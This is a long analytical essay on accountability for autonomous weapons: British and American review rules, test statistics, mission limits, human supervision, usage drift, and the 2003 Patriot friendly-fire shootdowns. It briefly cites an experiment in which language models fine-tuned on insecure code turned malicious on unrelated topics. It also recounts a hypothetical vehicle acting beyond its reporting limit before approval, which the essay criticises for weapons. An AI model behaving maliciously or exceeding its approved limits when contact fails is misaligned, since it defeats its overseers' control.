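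JSP 936 applies to AI throughout defence, including software that schedules maintenance, whereas the American Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. JSP 936 requires checks throughout a system's life, from planning and data collection to use and retirement, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Directive 3000.09 requires approval from three named offices at two fixed points, but only for weapons that meet its definition.

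The British and American arrangements each have a weakness in accountability that the other partly avoids. A British project team cannot escape scrutiny by arguing that its weapon is only semi-autonomous, because JSP 936 covers the AI either way. But when many people assess risk at many stages, an investigator may have trouble finding out who accepted a particular risk. In the American system, identifiable officials make a clear decision at each gate, provided that the weapon goes through the gates.

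### Certification in place of control

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks the debate about autonomous weapons overestimates human operators. People react slowly, tire and misread what they see, so keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee a better decision. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) she proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative to meaningful human control.

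Under her proposal, humans would remain responsible for the strategic decision that a target is legitimate. They would also certify the weapon, but only after objective and rigorous testing showed that it identifies targets better than humans would in similar circumstances and that it has safeguards against cyberattack.

A signed certificate fits the argument about expected use well, because whoever vouched for the weapon can later be asked what evidence they had. It also replaces a vague demand for control with a comparison that testers can carry out, at least where they can measure how often human crews make the same mistakes.

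But certification happens before the attack, sometimes years before. It won't satisfy someone who wants a human to weigh the circumstances of each strike, because the certifier can't know who will be nearby, such as a herder driving past. The certificate also covers only "similar circumstances", and establishing much even about those takes surprisingly many tests.

### What 300 clean trials prove

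Suppose the munition makes 300 independent passes over trucks in the desert and attacks none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 0.049 when *p* is 1%. A munition that fails at least 1% of the time would therefore produce 300 clean passes less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean trials.

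A munition that mistakenly attacks one truck in two hundred would still get through all 300 test passes without a mistake about 22% of the time. Testers need roughly 3,000 trials without a mistake to lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1%, and roughly 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. A single mistake in the 300 passes raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The trials must also be independent. If the testers fly each of 30 set-ups ten times, and the munition always does the same thing in the same set-up, the 300 flights count as only 30 independent trials. The bound is then about 9.5%.

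A weapon with a good overall figure may also have been badly tested in one condition. Suppose 290 of the passes took place around midday and ten at dusk. Ten passes without a failure show only that the failure rate at dusk is below about 26%. A commander who launches mostly in the evening cannot rely on the 1% figure, because her mix of conditions differs from that of the trials.

Outside the tested conditions, the trials guarantee nothing. Suppose that 20% of the munition's actual encounters fall outside them, and that nobody has any other evidence about those encounters. In the worst case the munition fails in every one, and the bound on its overall failure rate becomes:

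0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208, or about 21%.

This is not a forecast, since the munition may do nearly as well in the untested conditions as in the tested ones. Engineers may have good reasons to expect this, from simulations or similar weapons, but the argument must rest on those reasons because the 300 trials cannot support it.

Ten times as many trials in the same conditions would lower the bound only from 20.8% to about 20.1%, while reducing the share of untested encounters from 20% to 5% would lower it to about 6%. An army can reduce this share by testing in more conditions, or by setting limits for each mission that keep the munition within the conditions already tested.

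NSPM-11 defines two terms that correspond to the two parts of the sum. Reliability is performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". The 300 passes measure reliability. A certifier who compares the munition with human crews needs to specify which of the two is being compared. If crews mistake 5% of trucks for armoured vehicles, the munition makes fewer such mistakes in the tested conditions, but a bound of 21% does not support a claim that it will do so in the war.

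### Why learned systems strain the method

The arithmetic applies to any weapon, including a shell with a mechanical fuse. But engineers who understand the fuse can often explain why it will behave in heavy rain as it did in light rain. A learned recognition system is trained on examples, which adjust millions or billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from those weights what it will do with an unfamiliar vehicle. There is less reason to trust it in conditions between those tested, and it can go wrong in several ways.

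Conditions in the field may come to differ from the training data. Russian crews in Ukraine welded cages and then whole metal sheds onto their tanks as protection against drones, and some of the tanks ended up looking more like barns. A recogniser trained on pre-war photographs would have had no examples of such vehicles. It also may not flag them as unfamiliar, because many such systems assign high confidence to images unlike anything in their training data.

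A second danger is that the system learns a proxy, a feature that happens to accompany the target, such as the snow in photographs of wolves or the clouds in photographs of tanks. Ordinary testing can miss this. Suppose that every armoured vehicle in the munition's training data had a running engine and every truck was parked and cold. The munition might learn to attack warm vehicles. If the testers set up their range in the same way, it will pass 300 trials, and 3,000 more would not expose the fault. To expose it, they have to test with cold tanks and hot trucks, which requires them to suspect the pattern first.

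Enemies look for such weaknesses. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which engineers spent days training a detection system on marines walking around. The marines then tried to reach it unseen, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted across the field, two crept up under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognize people walking, so it missed marines who approached in other ways. This is an anecdote about a prototype, not a measurement, but it shows why the Directive requires testing against adversaries who adapt. Tests in which soldiers cross the range in the usual way will not reveal this fault.

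Software updates cause a different problem because they change the weapon after it has been tested. Wood and Hamilton observe that small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly, often in ways that are hard to detect. They cite an experiment in which language models trained on insecure code began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. The experiment shows that a narrow change can have wide effects, which testers may miss if they check only the part that was meant to change. It does not show how often an updated munition would behave unexpectedly, because a language model is very different from a target recogniser.

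There are still strong military reasons to update the munition. Retraining it on recent images would help it recognise tanks that look like barns. The Directive requires testers to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data to correct unintended behaviour. But reprogramming quickly leaves less time to find out what else the correction has changed.

A weapon that keeps learning in the field would be harder still to test. With an update, someone decides to install a new version, and testers can examine it first. A munition that adjusted its own weights after each flight would change slightly each time, and two from the same box might soon behave differently, so a commander could not look up how hers would act. Developers can keep most of the benefit of learning by freezing the weights before fielding and using collected data to retrain the system elsewhere,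 which leaves a numbered version that people can test.

CSIS would treat a software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That makes sense for testing, because parts that pass their own tests can still be dangerous when networked together. A sensor that flags even doubtful targets may be fine if another system checks its reports, but dangerous if the next system treats every report as confirmed.

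### When a change makes a different weapon

Not every update can go back to three of the most senior officials in the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review when a modified version of an approved weapon differs substantially in any of five respects, so that it falls outside what the reviewers approved:

- the system's algorithms
- the missions it is for
- the environments in which it is to operate
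- the targets it is to attack
- the countermeasures that its users expect from the enemy.

The first of these concerns the machine's inner workings, and the other four concern its expected use. Even a munition with only minor software changes may need a new approval if the army now intends to use it in towns.

The rule is less clear about an unmodified weapon. If the enemy starts using decoys, the munition is physically the same, but the old test results no longer describe what it will do. The Directive deals with this mainly by requiring the service that owns the weapon to watch for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. But somebody has to notice the decoys and have the authority to stop using the munition until testers have investigated them.

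Smaller changes need testing even when they don't require a new senior review. After the initial operational tests, testers must check that any further change has not degraded critical safety features. They must also identify any new "operating states", or conditions that the system itself can be in, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order separate tests for each. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need retesting.

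The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews includes in the scope of legal review existing weapons whose function a state alters and weapons that a state modifies after they have passed review. It is difficult to say whether a learned system's function has changed. Retraining may leave the specification untouched, with the same six models of tank listed as targets, and still make the munition more likely to attack buses.

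"Substantially" therefore needs a practical definition, and a reasonable one is that the old evidence no longer supports the old approval. Developers could keep a fixed set of tests that covers every line of the statement of expected use, including the known failures, and run each new version through them. If a version does at least as well on every test and has no new purpose, someone of modest rank could approve it and record the decision. A version that does worse on any test, or that the army wants to use for something new, would go back to the reviewers. The tests would need refreshing, because developers who tune every version to the same set will eventually produce software that is good at passing those tests but not necessarily good at its expected use.

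### Time and people for testing

Testing this way requires range capacity. If a range can fly ten realistic passes a day, a fresh set of 300 takes 30 working days. If the developers retrain the munition every two weeks, two newer versions will arrive before the testers finish with the first. Wood and Hamilton write more generally that testing can take longer than a company needs to develop its next iteration, and that cutting red tape does not remove this difficulty.

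They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, to give advice at the company's discretion while it is still designing the weapon. They argue that if a review begins only when a weapon is ready for deployment, the authorities fall behind the technology, and the company has to rework every version built on top of any defect the review finds. Early advice should catch some mistakes before they require as much rework. But the advisers cannot stop anything, since the company may consult or ignore them, and they may later find it awkward to criticise a design they helped to shape, so somebody independent still has to run the tests.

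In the United States, that independent capacity shrank in 2025. In May, Hegseth ordered the office of the director of operational test and evaluation cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. Under the Directive, this office oversees the standards for realistic operational testing of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides what data the services must collect after fielding. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and slowed programmes down. The military services run their own tests, but they also have an interest in acquiring the weapons.

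Other measures point towards more testing. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defence authorisation act. Many speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards and frameworks for its use of AI. NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range for national security, which depends on Congress providing the money. It also gave officials 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI systems. Shared methods would make it easier to compare results between programmes.

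## Keeping the actual use within the approved limits

After reviewers approve a weapon, the deployer has to keep each mission within the approved conditions. She compares the scene with those conditions and rejects the weapon if they don't match. If they do, she sets limits for the mission, has someone watch it, and stops it if conditions change. Somebody should record who knew what and who decided what at each step, because an investigator will need those notes if the mission goes wrong.

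### One mission from start to finish

Suppose that at 15:00 scouts report enemy tanks in a 10 km² stretch of desert, and the commander considers sending the loitering munition. She checks each line of the statement of expected use, including whether the tanks are one of the six listed models, whether the wind will stay below 40 km/h, and whether refugees or market traffic have crossed the area in the past 24 hours. Most of the answers come from other people, so the record should give the source and time of each. For example, an entry might read "no traffic, drone footage up to 14:40", followed by the name of the lieutenant who watched it. The lieutenant would then have to explain missing a bus that appears in the footage, and the commander would have to explain accepting footage that stopped at noon.

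If any line does not match, the commander should use something else. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, considers autonomous weapons without direct supervision safe and reliable only when the environment is known in advance and is highly predictable or controllable, and the enemy has no chance to use decoys. Much of a war does not meet these conditions, so a unit that never rejects the munition is probably not checking. Reviewers can also use a note of each rejection to decide which conditions to test next. If the commander goes ahead despite a difference, a note should give her reasons and name whoever allowed the exception.

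Next she sets the context controls. SIPRI distinguishes three kinds, which are limits on the weapon's targets, time and area, measures that keep civilians out of the area, and arrangements for human supervision. For this mission she might allow only two of the six tank models, set a limit of 30 minutes, and post soldiers on the one track into the area to turn traffic back. According to the ICRC, armed forces already use barriers in this way around some autonomous weapons. Her limits will often be narrower than those in the approval, because the approval covers every suitable desert and she knows this one. In Kwik's framework, her limits are part of what makes her a cause of the result, so the record should include the limits she considered and rejected. A commander who allowed two hours when 30 minutes would have been enough must explain why.

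During the flight, an operator watches the munition's position, the remaining time, the wind and the camera picture. The commander should decide before launch which events will end the mission, such as a civilian vehicle on the track or a lost satellite signal, because there will be no time to debate them during the flight. The system should log what appeared on the operator's screen so that investigators can tell whether the operator ignored a bus or never saw it.

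If someone orders a stop, the log has to record when they gave the order, when it took effect, and what the munition did in between. A munition that finds no target dives into an empty area when its time runs out, and somebody has to check that the area is still empty.

### How the time limit affects the risk

Suppose civilian vehicles enter this desert at an average rate of 0.1 per square kilometre per hour. Over 10 km² that makes one vehicle an hour on average. If they arrive independently of one another and at a steady rate, the probability that at least one enters within *t* hours is

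1 − e^(−0.1 × 10 × *t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*).

This is about 39% for half an hour, 63% for the full approved hour and 86% for two hours. The risk depends only on the area multiplied by the time, so searching 5 km² for an hour carries the same risk as searching 10 km² for half an hour. To bring the probability down to 5%, the commander would have to limit the search to about three minutes over the whole area, or to half a square kilometre for an hour. So even in a nearly empty desert, she cannot rely on civilians staying away for long, and has to rely partly on the munition's ability to recognise them.

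If the munition comes across every vehicle that enters the area and attacks one civilian vehicle in two hundred, the probability of a wrongful strike is about 0.25% in half an hour and 1% in two hours. If all the vehicles are buses and it attacks half of them, those probabilities rise to about 22% and 63%.

The assumption of a steady rate becomes less plausible as the mission gets longer. The mission itself can change the conditions under which the commander approved it. For example, the munition's first strike may frighten people in a village just beyond the 5 km limit into leaving by car. If traffic rises tenfold in the second hour, the expected number of vehicles over two hours is 11 instead of 2.

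Her other information also goes out of date. A munition launched in full daylight may still be circling at dusk, when nobody knows how it treats trucks in that light. The tank crews may have surrendered by then. Amoroso and Tamburrini single out loitering weapons in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* because the conditions that justified activating one may change quickly while it is still searching. A commander who wants to extend a mission should therefore treat the extension as a new launch and go through the whole list again.

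### Whether someone must be able to intervene

A live link would let an operator call off the munition when a bus appears. According to Eklund, the main participants in the debate disagree on whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation.

The ICRC wants new rules to require effective supervision and timely intervention. It notes that human operators already supervise almost all existing autonomous weapons in real time, except mines, which it classes as simple autonomous weapons. SIPRI says there is also a military reason for supervision, since in most foreseeable combat someone has to handle situations that the programmers did not anticipate.

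Amoroso and Tamburrini propose different degrees of control for different missions. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can veto.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation.

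The first two levels match their default that a human chooses the target. They would allow the fourth level for systems that defend ships, vehicles or bases with people in them, but would never allow the fifth. For attacks on crewed vehicles in a desert without civilians, they require at least the third level, so a human would have to approve each of the munition's targets. The usual definition of autonomous weapons covers only the fourth and fifth levels, so their rules would not allow the desert munition to be used as an autonomous weapon.

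The Dutch government took nearly the opposite position, that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this argument is somewhat persuasive for known targets, such as a bunker on a map, but find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during the mission. They add that when civilians are present, the state still owes them care but has given up its means of influencing what happens.

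Horowitz and Scharre think a general power to recall weapons is infeasible. *Meaningful Human Command* adds that an enemy can jam the link to the weapon, and that waiting for a human gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy.

The usefulness of a link depends largely on how long the mission lasts. It helps little on a three-minute flight over ground the commander has just inspected, but a lot when a munition circles for two hours. It seems sensible to treat the link as another context control. If the reviewers approved a 60-minute flight because an operator would be watching, a munition that loses its link has left its approved use and should dive into its empty area. Where the enemy jams the link every day, the commander needs shorter missions or a different weapon.

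Such limits will not satisfy people who object on moral grounds to a machine choosing whom to kill, because the machine still chooses, even during a three-minute flight. SIPRI notes that a strict version of their view would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons that endanger people.

### Deciding in advance

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes a way to keep commanders responsible when nobody can intervene. Her chapter has the same main title as the 2026 paper, *Meaningful Human Command*, but makes a different proposal. She adapts the advance care directive used in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. In an "advance control directive", a commander makes the decisions before the mission, without time pressure, and the machine later carries them out at a speed, or over a period, that no human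 could follow.

To prepare a directive, the commander works with lawyers, engineers and operations experts in a simulator. They slow down a fast weapon or speed up a slow one until people can follow each decision. The directive describes the machine, the conditions in which it may operate and the missions it may carry out. It also sets out the legal rules, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and which functions are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the commander's. The commander who signs it must know the system intimately. Devitt suggests that a more senior commander should also understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

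During the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the baseline data in the directive. When the communications link returns, it sends the commander a record of what it did.

An advance control directive is close to a signed statement of expected use for a single mission. Devitt argues that misleading or missing information undermines the directive, just as it undermines a patient's consent, and that a commander who received only part of the facts may not be morally responsible for the result.

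The medical comparison is only partly encouraging. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility in advance. She replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that, unlike a patient, it will not change its mind. That addresses the difficulties that come from the patient, but conditions in war change at least as quickly as in a hospital. The machine can also detect a difference from the baseline only if its sensors and software can pick it up. If a munition mistakes a bus for a tank where a tank was expected, the comparison may show no difference.

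In their 2026 proposal, Adam Hepworth and three colleagues build on mission command, in which a superior officer sets the purpose and limits of a task and lets the subordinate decide how to do it. Under their "meaningful human command", a machine receives the commander's intent, limits on its actions, and a list of events it must report. They try to design the machine's constraints and preferences so that its decisions reflect the same legal and ethical factors as the commander's, rather than trying to predict everything it will do.

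Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with an invented story about an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. They see this as mission command working as it should.

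An ambulance crew that loses contact can reasonably act first and get approval later, but a weapon that cannot reach its commander should keep to its approved limits or abort the mission. If the weapon could exceed those limits whenever the link failed, an enemy could cause this by jamming the signal. A commander also cannot usefully approve a strike after it has killed someone, and doing so would confuse the record by attaching his name to a choice he did not make.

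Hepworth and colleagues also want accountability to work through the whole military unit. That may help with training and discipline, but an investigator will still want to know which officer set the limit and who decided what the vehicle could do if it lost contact.

### The supervisor who controls nothing

A live link gives someone the chance to intervene, but that person may not take it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes and to give too little weight to other evidence. Ordinary experience encourages this bias. If 199 of the munition's 200 selections are correct, an operator who lets every attack proceed will be right 99.5% of the time. Checking each selection will nearly always turn up nothing wrong, and after a few weeks it will look like wasted effort. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Patriot shootdowns as a tragic example of this bias.

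Boredom has a similar effect. Devitt expects human attention to wane when a system does little for long periods. When the system acts faster than people can follow, they may avoid intervening even if things are going badly, for fear of being blamed. SIPRI describes a "moral buffer", in which users feel less responsible because they have mentally shifted responsibility to the machine.

Even an attentive and conscientious operator may have no real control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop with three functions: sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and intervening. The loop fails if the intervention comes at the wrong time. Suppose a munition shows its operator a picture eight seconds before impact. She needs four seconds to notice the picture and six to recognise a bus in it, and her command takes two more to reach the munition.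 The command arrives four seconds too late, even though she made no mistake. If she supervises six munitions at once, the delay will often be longer.

The F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's account on the ICRC's blog could not see his target either, but intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander had already examined it. The munition, in its last eight seconds, selects a vehicle that nobody has examined. An operator in this position may become what Devitt, following the researcher Madeleine Elish, calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system despite having too small a part in it to control anything.

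An army can test during exercises whether its operators are in control of the weapons they supervise. Instructors can insert simulated buses into the video feed and count how many attacks on them the operators stop in time. If they stop two in twenty, reviewers should not approve longer missions on the ground that an operator will be watching. The log of a real mission should show how many munitions the operator was supervising and how many seconds she had to stop each attack. Investigators need those figures to judge whether an operator who did not press the stop button had a realistic chance to do so.

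### How use drifts

A unit can go beyond a weapon's approved use without anyone deciding to. The ICRC says armed forces currently tend to use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. It warns of a recent trend towards looser limits on both targets and locations.

Use of the desert munition could depart from what was approved in several ways. If the enemy runs short of tanks, the crew may add supply trucks to the target list. A tank is military by its nature, but a truck becomes a lawful target only through its use or intended use, and the ICRC considers a generalised target profile badly suited to recognising that. As the front moves towards a town, the distance to the nearest inhabited building may shrink from 5 km to 4 and then to 2. Mechanics may fit a larger battery, which lets the munition search for two hours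 and, in the earlier example, raises the chance of meeting a civilian vehicle from 63% to 86%.

Jamming changes crews' habits as well as their equipment. The commander may cancel the mission the first time the video link fails, but after a month of failures her crews may routinely launch without video.

The army may also give munitions to an ally, whose soldiers receive a translated manual but never hear about the buses. An ally that has joined Additional Protocol I must conduct its own weapons review, but that review will be of limited use if the first army doesn't share its test results.

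Small extensions add up because people tend to compare each mission with the previous one. Ten successive extensions of 10% turn a 60-minute limit into about 156 minutes, though no single extension looks drastic. Comparing every mission with the original approval prevents this, if the crew has a copy of it.

### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier's restrictions on its product also show how it expects the product to be used, and suppliers often know the product's weaknesses better than anyone. In Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, the head of Anthropic explained the refusal described in the previous section. The company had two limits on military use, one on mass surveillance of Americans and the other on fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons.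 He did not rule out these weapons permanently, and offered to work with the US defence department to make the systems more reliable.

In March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled against one designation. She found no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That court rejected the claim of retaliation, which Lin had accepted. Anthropic petitioned against the decision on 13 October. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the full appeals court would probably rehear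 the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Anthropic feared that its model would make mistakes in a weapon, while the department feared that the model would stop working during an operation. The appeals court took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Either event would be a mismatch between expected and actual use. A limit built into the software may halt a mission, whereas a contractual limit only prohibits certain uses. Suppliers therefore need to disclose any built-in limits before testing begins, so that testers can find out when they take effect.

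A commander who had read Amodei's warning and still used the model in an autonomous weapon could hardly claim she had not been warned. But the warning gives no error rates, targets or conditions, so it is too general to check actual use against. A supplier also cannot make the armed forces accept its terms. Even Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to reject those terms and choose another company, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

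### Signs of drift

A commander can look for drift in her own unit's records and routines:

- The same line of the approval needs an exception again and again.
- The front has moved, but nobody has rejected the munition for weeks.
- Officers write "vehicles" in their orders, where the approval lists six models of tank.
- The software version, battery or warhead differs from the one that the testers used, or the crew has not had the training that the approval assumes.
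- Operators almost never intervene, or take one second over a picture that took them six in training.
- Flights without a working link have become normal.
- The munition picks out more targets than it used to. If it averaged two an hour in comparable conditions, six or more should turn up by chance in only about one hour in sixty.

There may be a harmless explanation, such as a large number of tanks in the area that week. The commander does not have to know the cause before she acts. She can ground the munition for a day while someone who did not plan the last ten missions compares those missions with the approval.

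## Finding out why a weapon did something unexpected

Responsibility for the death of the herder, whose water truck the desert munition misidentified as an armoured vehicle, is hardest to assign if everyone involved worked competently. Right after such a strike, nobody knows whether they did. A tester may have left something out of a report, a mechanic may have loaded the wrong software, or the enemy may have fed the munition a false position. Each explanation points to different people, so somebody has to establish the cause before anyone can fairly be blamed.

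### From the wreckage to the people who could have known

Investigators first have to preserve the evidence. Someone from outside the unit should do this, because the records may incriminate the people who keep them. That person grounds the other munitions with the same software, copies the logs from the operator's station, collects the wreckage and takes the names of witnesses, including villagers. The developers must keep a copy of the exact software version the munition used, which may soon be lost if they retrain the munition every two weeks.

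The investigators then work out what the munition sensed, when its software detected the truck, what type of vehicle it classified the truck as, what confidence it assigned, and what it showed the operator. The wording on the screen also matters because, as Trabucco suggests in her article for the Modern War Institute, an operator may react differently to a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it is not. Investigators can also run the recorded sensor data through the same software on a test bench. If the software selects the truck again, they can edit the recorded images so that the truck's sunlit side appears cooler and see whether the software still selects it.

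Investigators next compare the strike with the statement of expected use, line by line. Suppose the munition hit the truck at 17:50, when the sun was low but still up. The approval requires full daylight and lists trucks at dusk as untested. Whether the commander broke it depends on what the reviewers meant by "full daylight". Investigators should ask the reviewers before they learn whom their answer would clear.

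Different evidence points to different causes:

- **Departure by the user:** orders, launch times and equipment lists show a mission outside the approval.
- **Changed surroundings:** the munition repeats the mistake in trials under the new conditions but not under the old ones.
- **Design fault:** it repeats the mistake in conditions for which the developers built it.
- **Enemy interference:** radio recordings contain jamming or a false satellite signal, or a decoy lies near the wreckage.
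- **Chance:** the mistake fits a failure rate that testers had measured and reviewers had accepted.

One strike may have several causes. Investigators test each factor by asking whether the munition would still have hit the truck if that factor alone had been as expected.

Investigators should check the accepted strike rate before attributing strikes to chance, which is a tempting explanation because it seems to blame nobody. If the accepted rate is one truck struck in every two hundred encountered, there is a 39% probability of at least one strike in the first hundred encounters, so a single strike would not be surprising. Three or more strikes would happen only about 1.4% of the time at that rate, and investigators should then look for a fault.

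Finally, for each cause, investigators trace where information about it first existed, who received it and who had the authority to act on it. They need to look well beyond the operator. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, treats brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to enemy tricks as design problems rather than operator problems, because the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service.

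### Who holds the records

| Record | Usual holder | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, test results, known failures | Reviewers and testers | What people expected |
| Orders, exceptions, limits for the mission | The deployer's unit | Whether the use departed from the approval |
| Sensor data and internal log | The weapon or its ground station | What it detected and when |
| Software version, training data, fault reports | The developer | Whether the design was at fault |
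| Screen and voice recordings | The unit and its headquarters | What the operator knew |
| Repairs and modifications | Mechanics | Whether this was the weapon that testers had tested |
| Weather, traffic and radio signals | Other units and civil authorities | Whether the surroundings or the enemy caused the error |
| Wreckage and witnesses | Whoever controls the ground | What the weapon hit, and how |

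An army can order its own unit to hand over logs, but it may need a contract clause to get training data from the developer, so it should settle access to the developer's records when it buys the weapon. If the munition came down behind enemy lines, investigators may be unable to reach the wreckage or the witnesses.

One inquiry can also delay another. The British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists delays in inquiries into friendly fire (attacks on one's own side) during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. One inquiry, into a British tank that had fired on another, took 28 months. The board of inquiry did not start until the military police had finished, and it later needed a special facility because of depleted uranium dust. Another board waited for an American report.

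### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system tracks objects by radar and classifies them partly by how they move and whether they answer an identification signal. In automatic mode, it fires at a threat unless the crew stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, traces that mode to a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

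The Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The system operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software. The Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that this approach would suit heavy missile attacks but seemed a poor match for this war. In 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

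That ratio makes even a rare error dangerous. Suppose the system mistook one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile and recognised every real missile. It would have reported 41 false missiles and nine real ones, so a missile symbol would have been wrong 82% of the time. In a war with 900 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly sorties, the same system would have reported one false missile and 900 real ones, and a crew would have been right to trust it. The error rate is invented, but the example shows how a change in traffic alone can make sound training wrong.

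Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and the navigator.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry, which found eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than the known threat from Iraq. The rules of engagement did not do enough to protect a friendly aircraft that met those criteria. Crews had learned to fire early and trust the system, and had little practice with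 false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was operating apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was making the decision. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the two signals that could have identified the Tornado. The aircraft's transponder should have answered the other but had failed, probably because of a power loss that the cockpit did not display. The planners took too little account of the Patriots' positions when they set the return route, and the instructions for flying without a working transponder were misleading.

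The board could be this specific because it had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from both countries' personnel. US Central Command's separate inquiry blamed the failed transponder for the misidentification. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), that inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures without negligence, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The two inquiries are compatible. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted those rules among the causes.

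After the Tornado's loss, commanders had the batteries keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. By Hawley's account, a ballistic missile appeared on the radar on 2 April, and the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

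Accounts differ on what happened. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says there was no ballistic missile. In Hawley's account, a person gave an order without realising that the machine would fire as a result, and the interceptor searched for a missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's version, in which two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile and grew more confident because they agreed. In that version, a person at the command centre decided to fire and ordered the launch.

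Better records might have settled this. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion, reported in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that none of its electronic data recorders was working. His sources, some of them anonymous, also said that another battery, about 100 miles to the south, had orders to fire at a second F/A-18 that its radar showed as a missile. Its officers had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire.

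Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings, and its spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. But NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a finding that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the recommendation was an obvious case of hindsight bias. The recommendation is consistent with Central Command's statement, since commanders need not follow such advice. The pilot's father, Dennis White, said that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible, and told Riggs that he worried the Army might make them scapegoats for technical problems.

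### Who knew about the Patriot's errors

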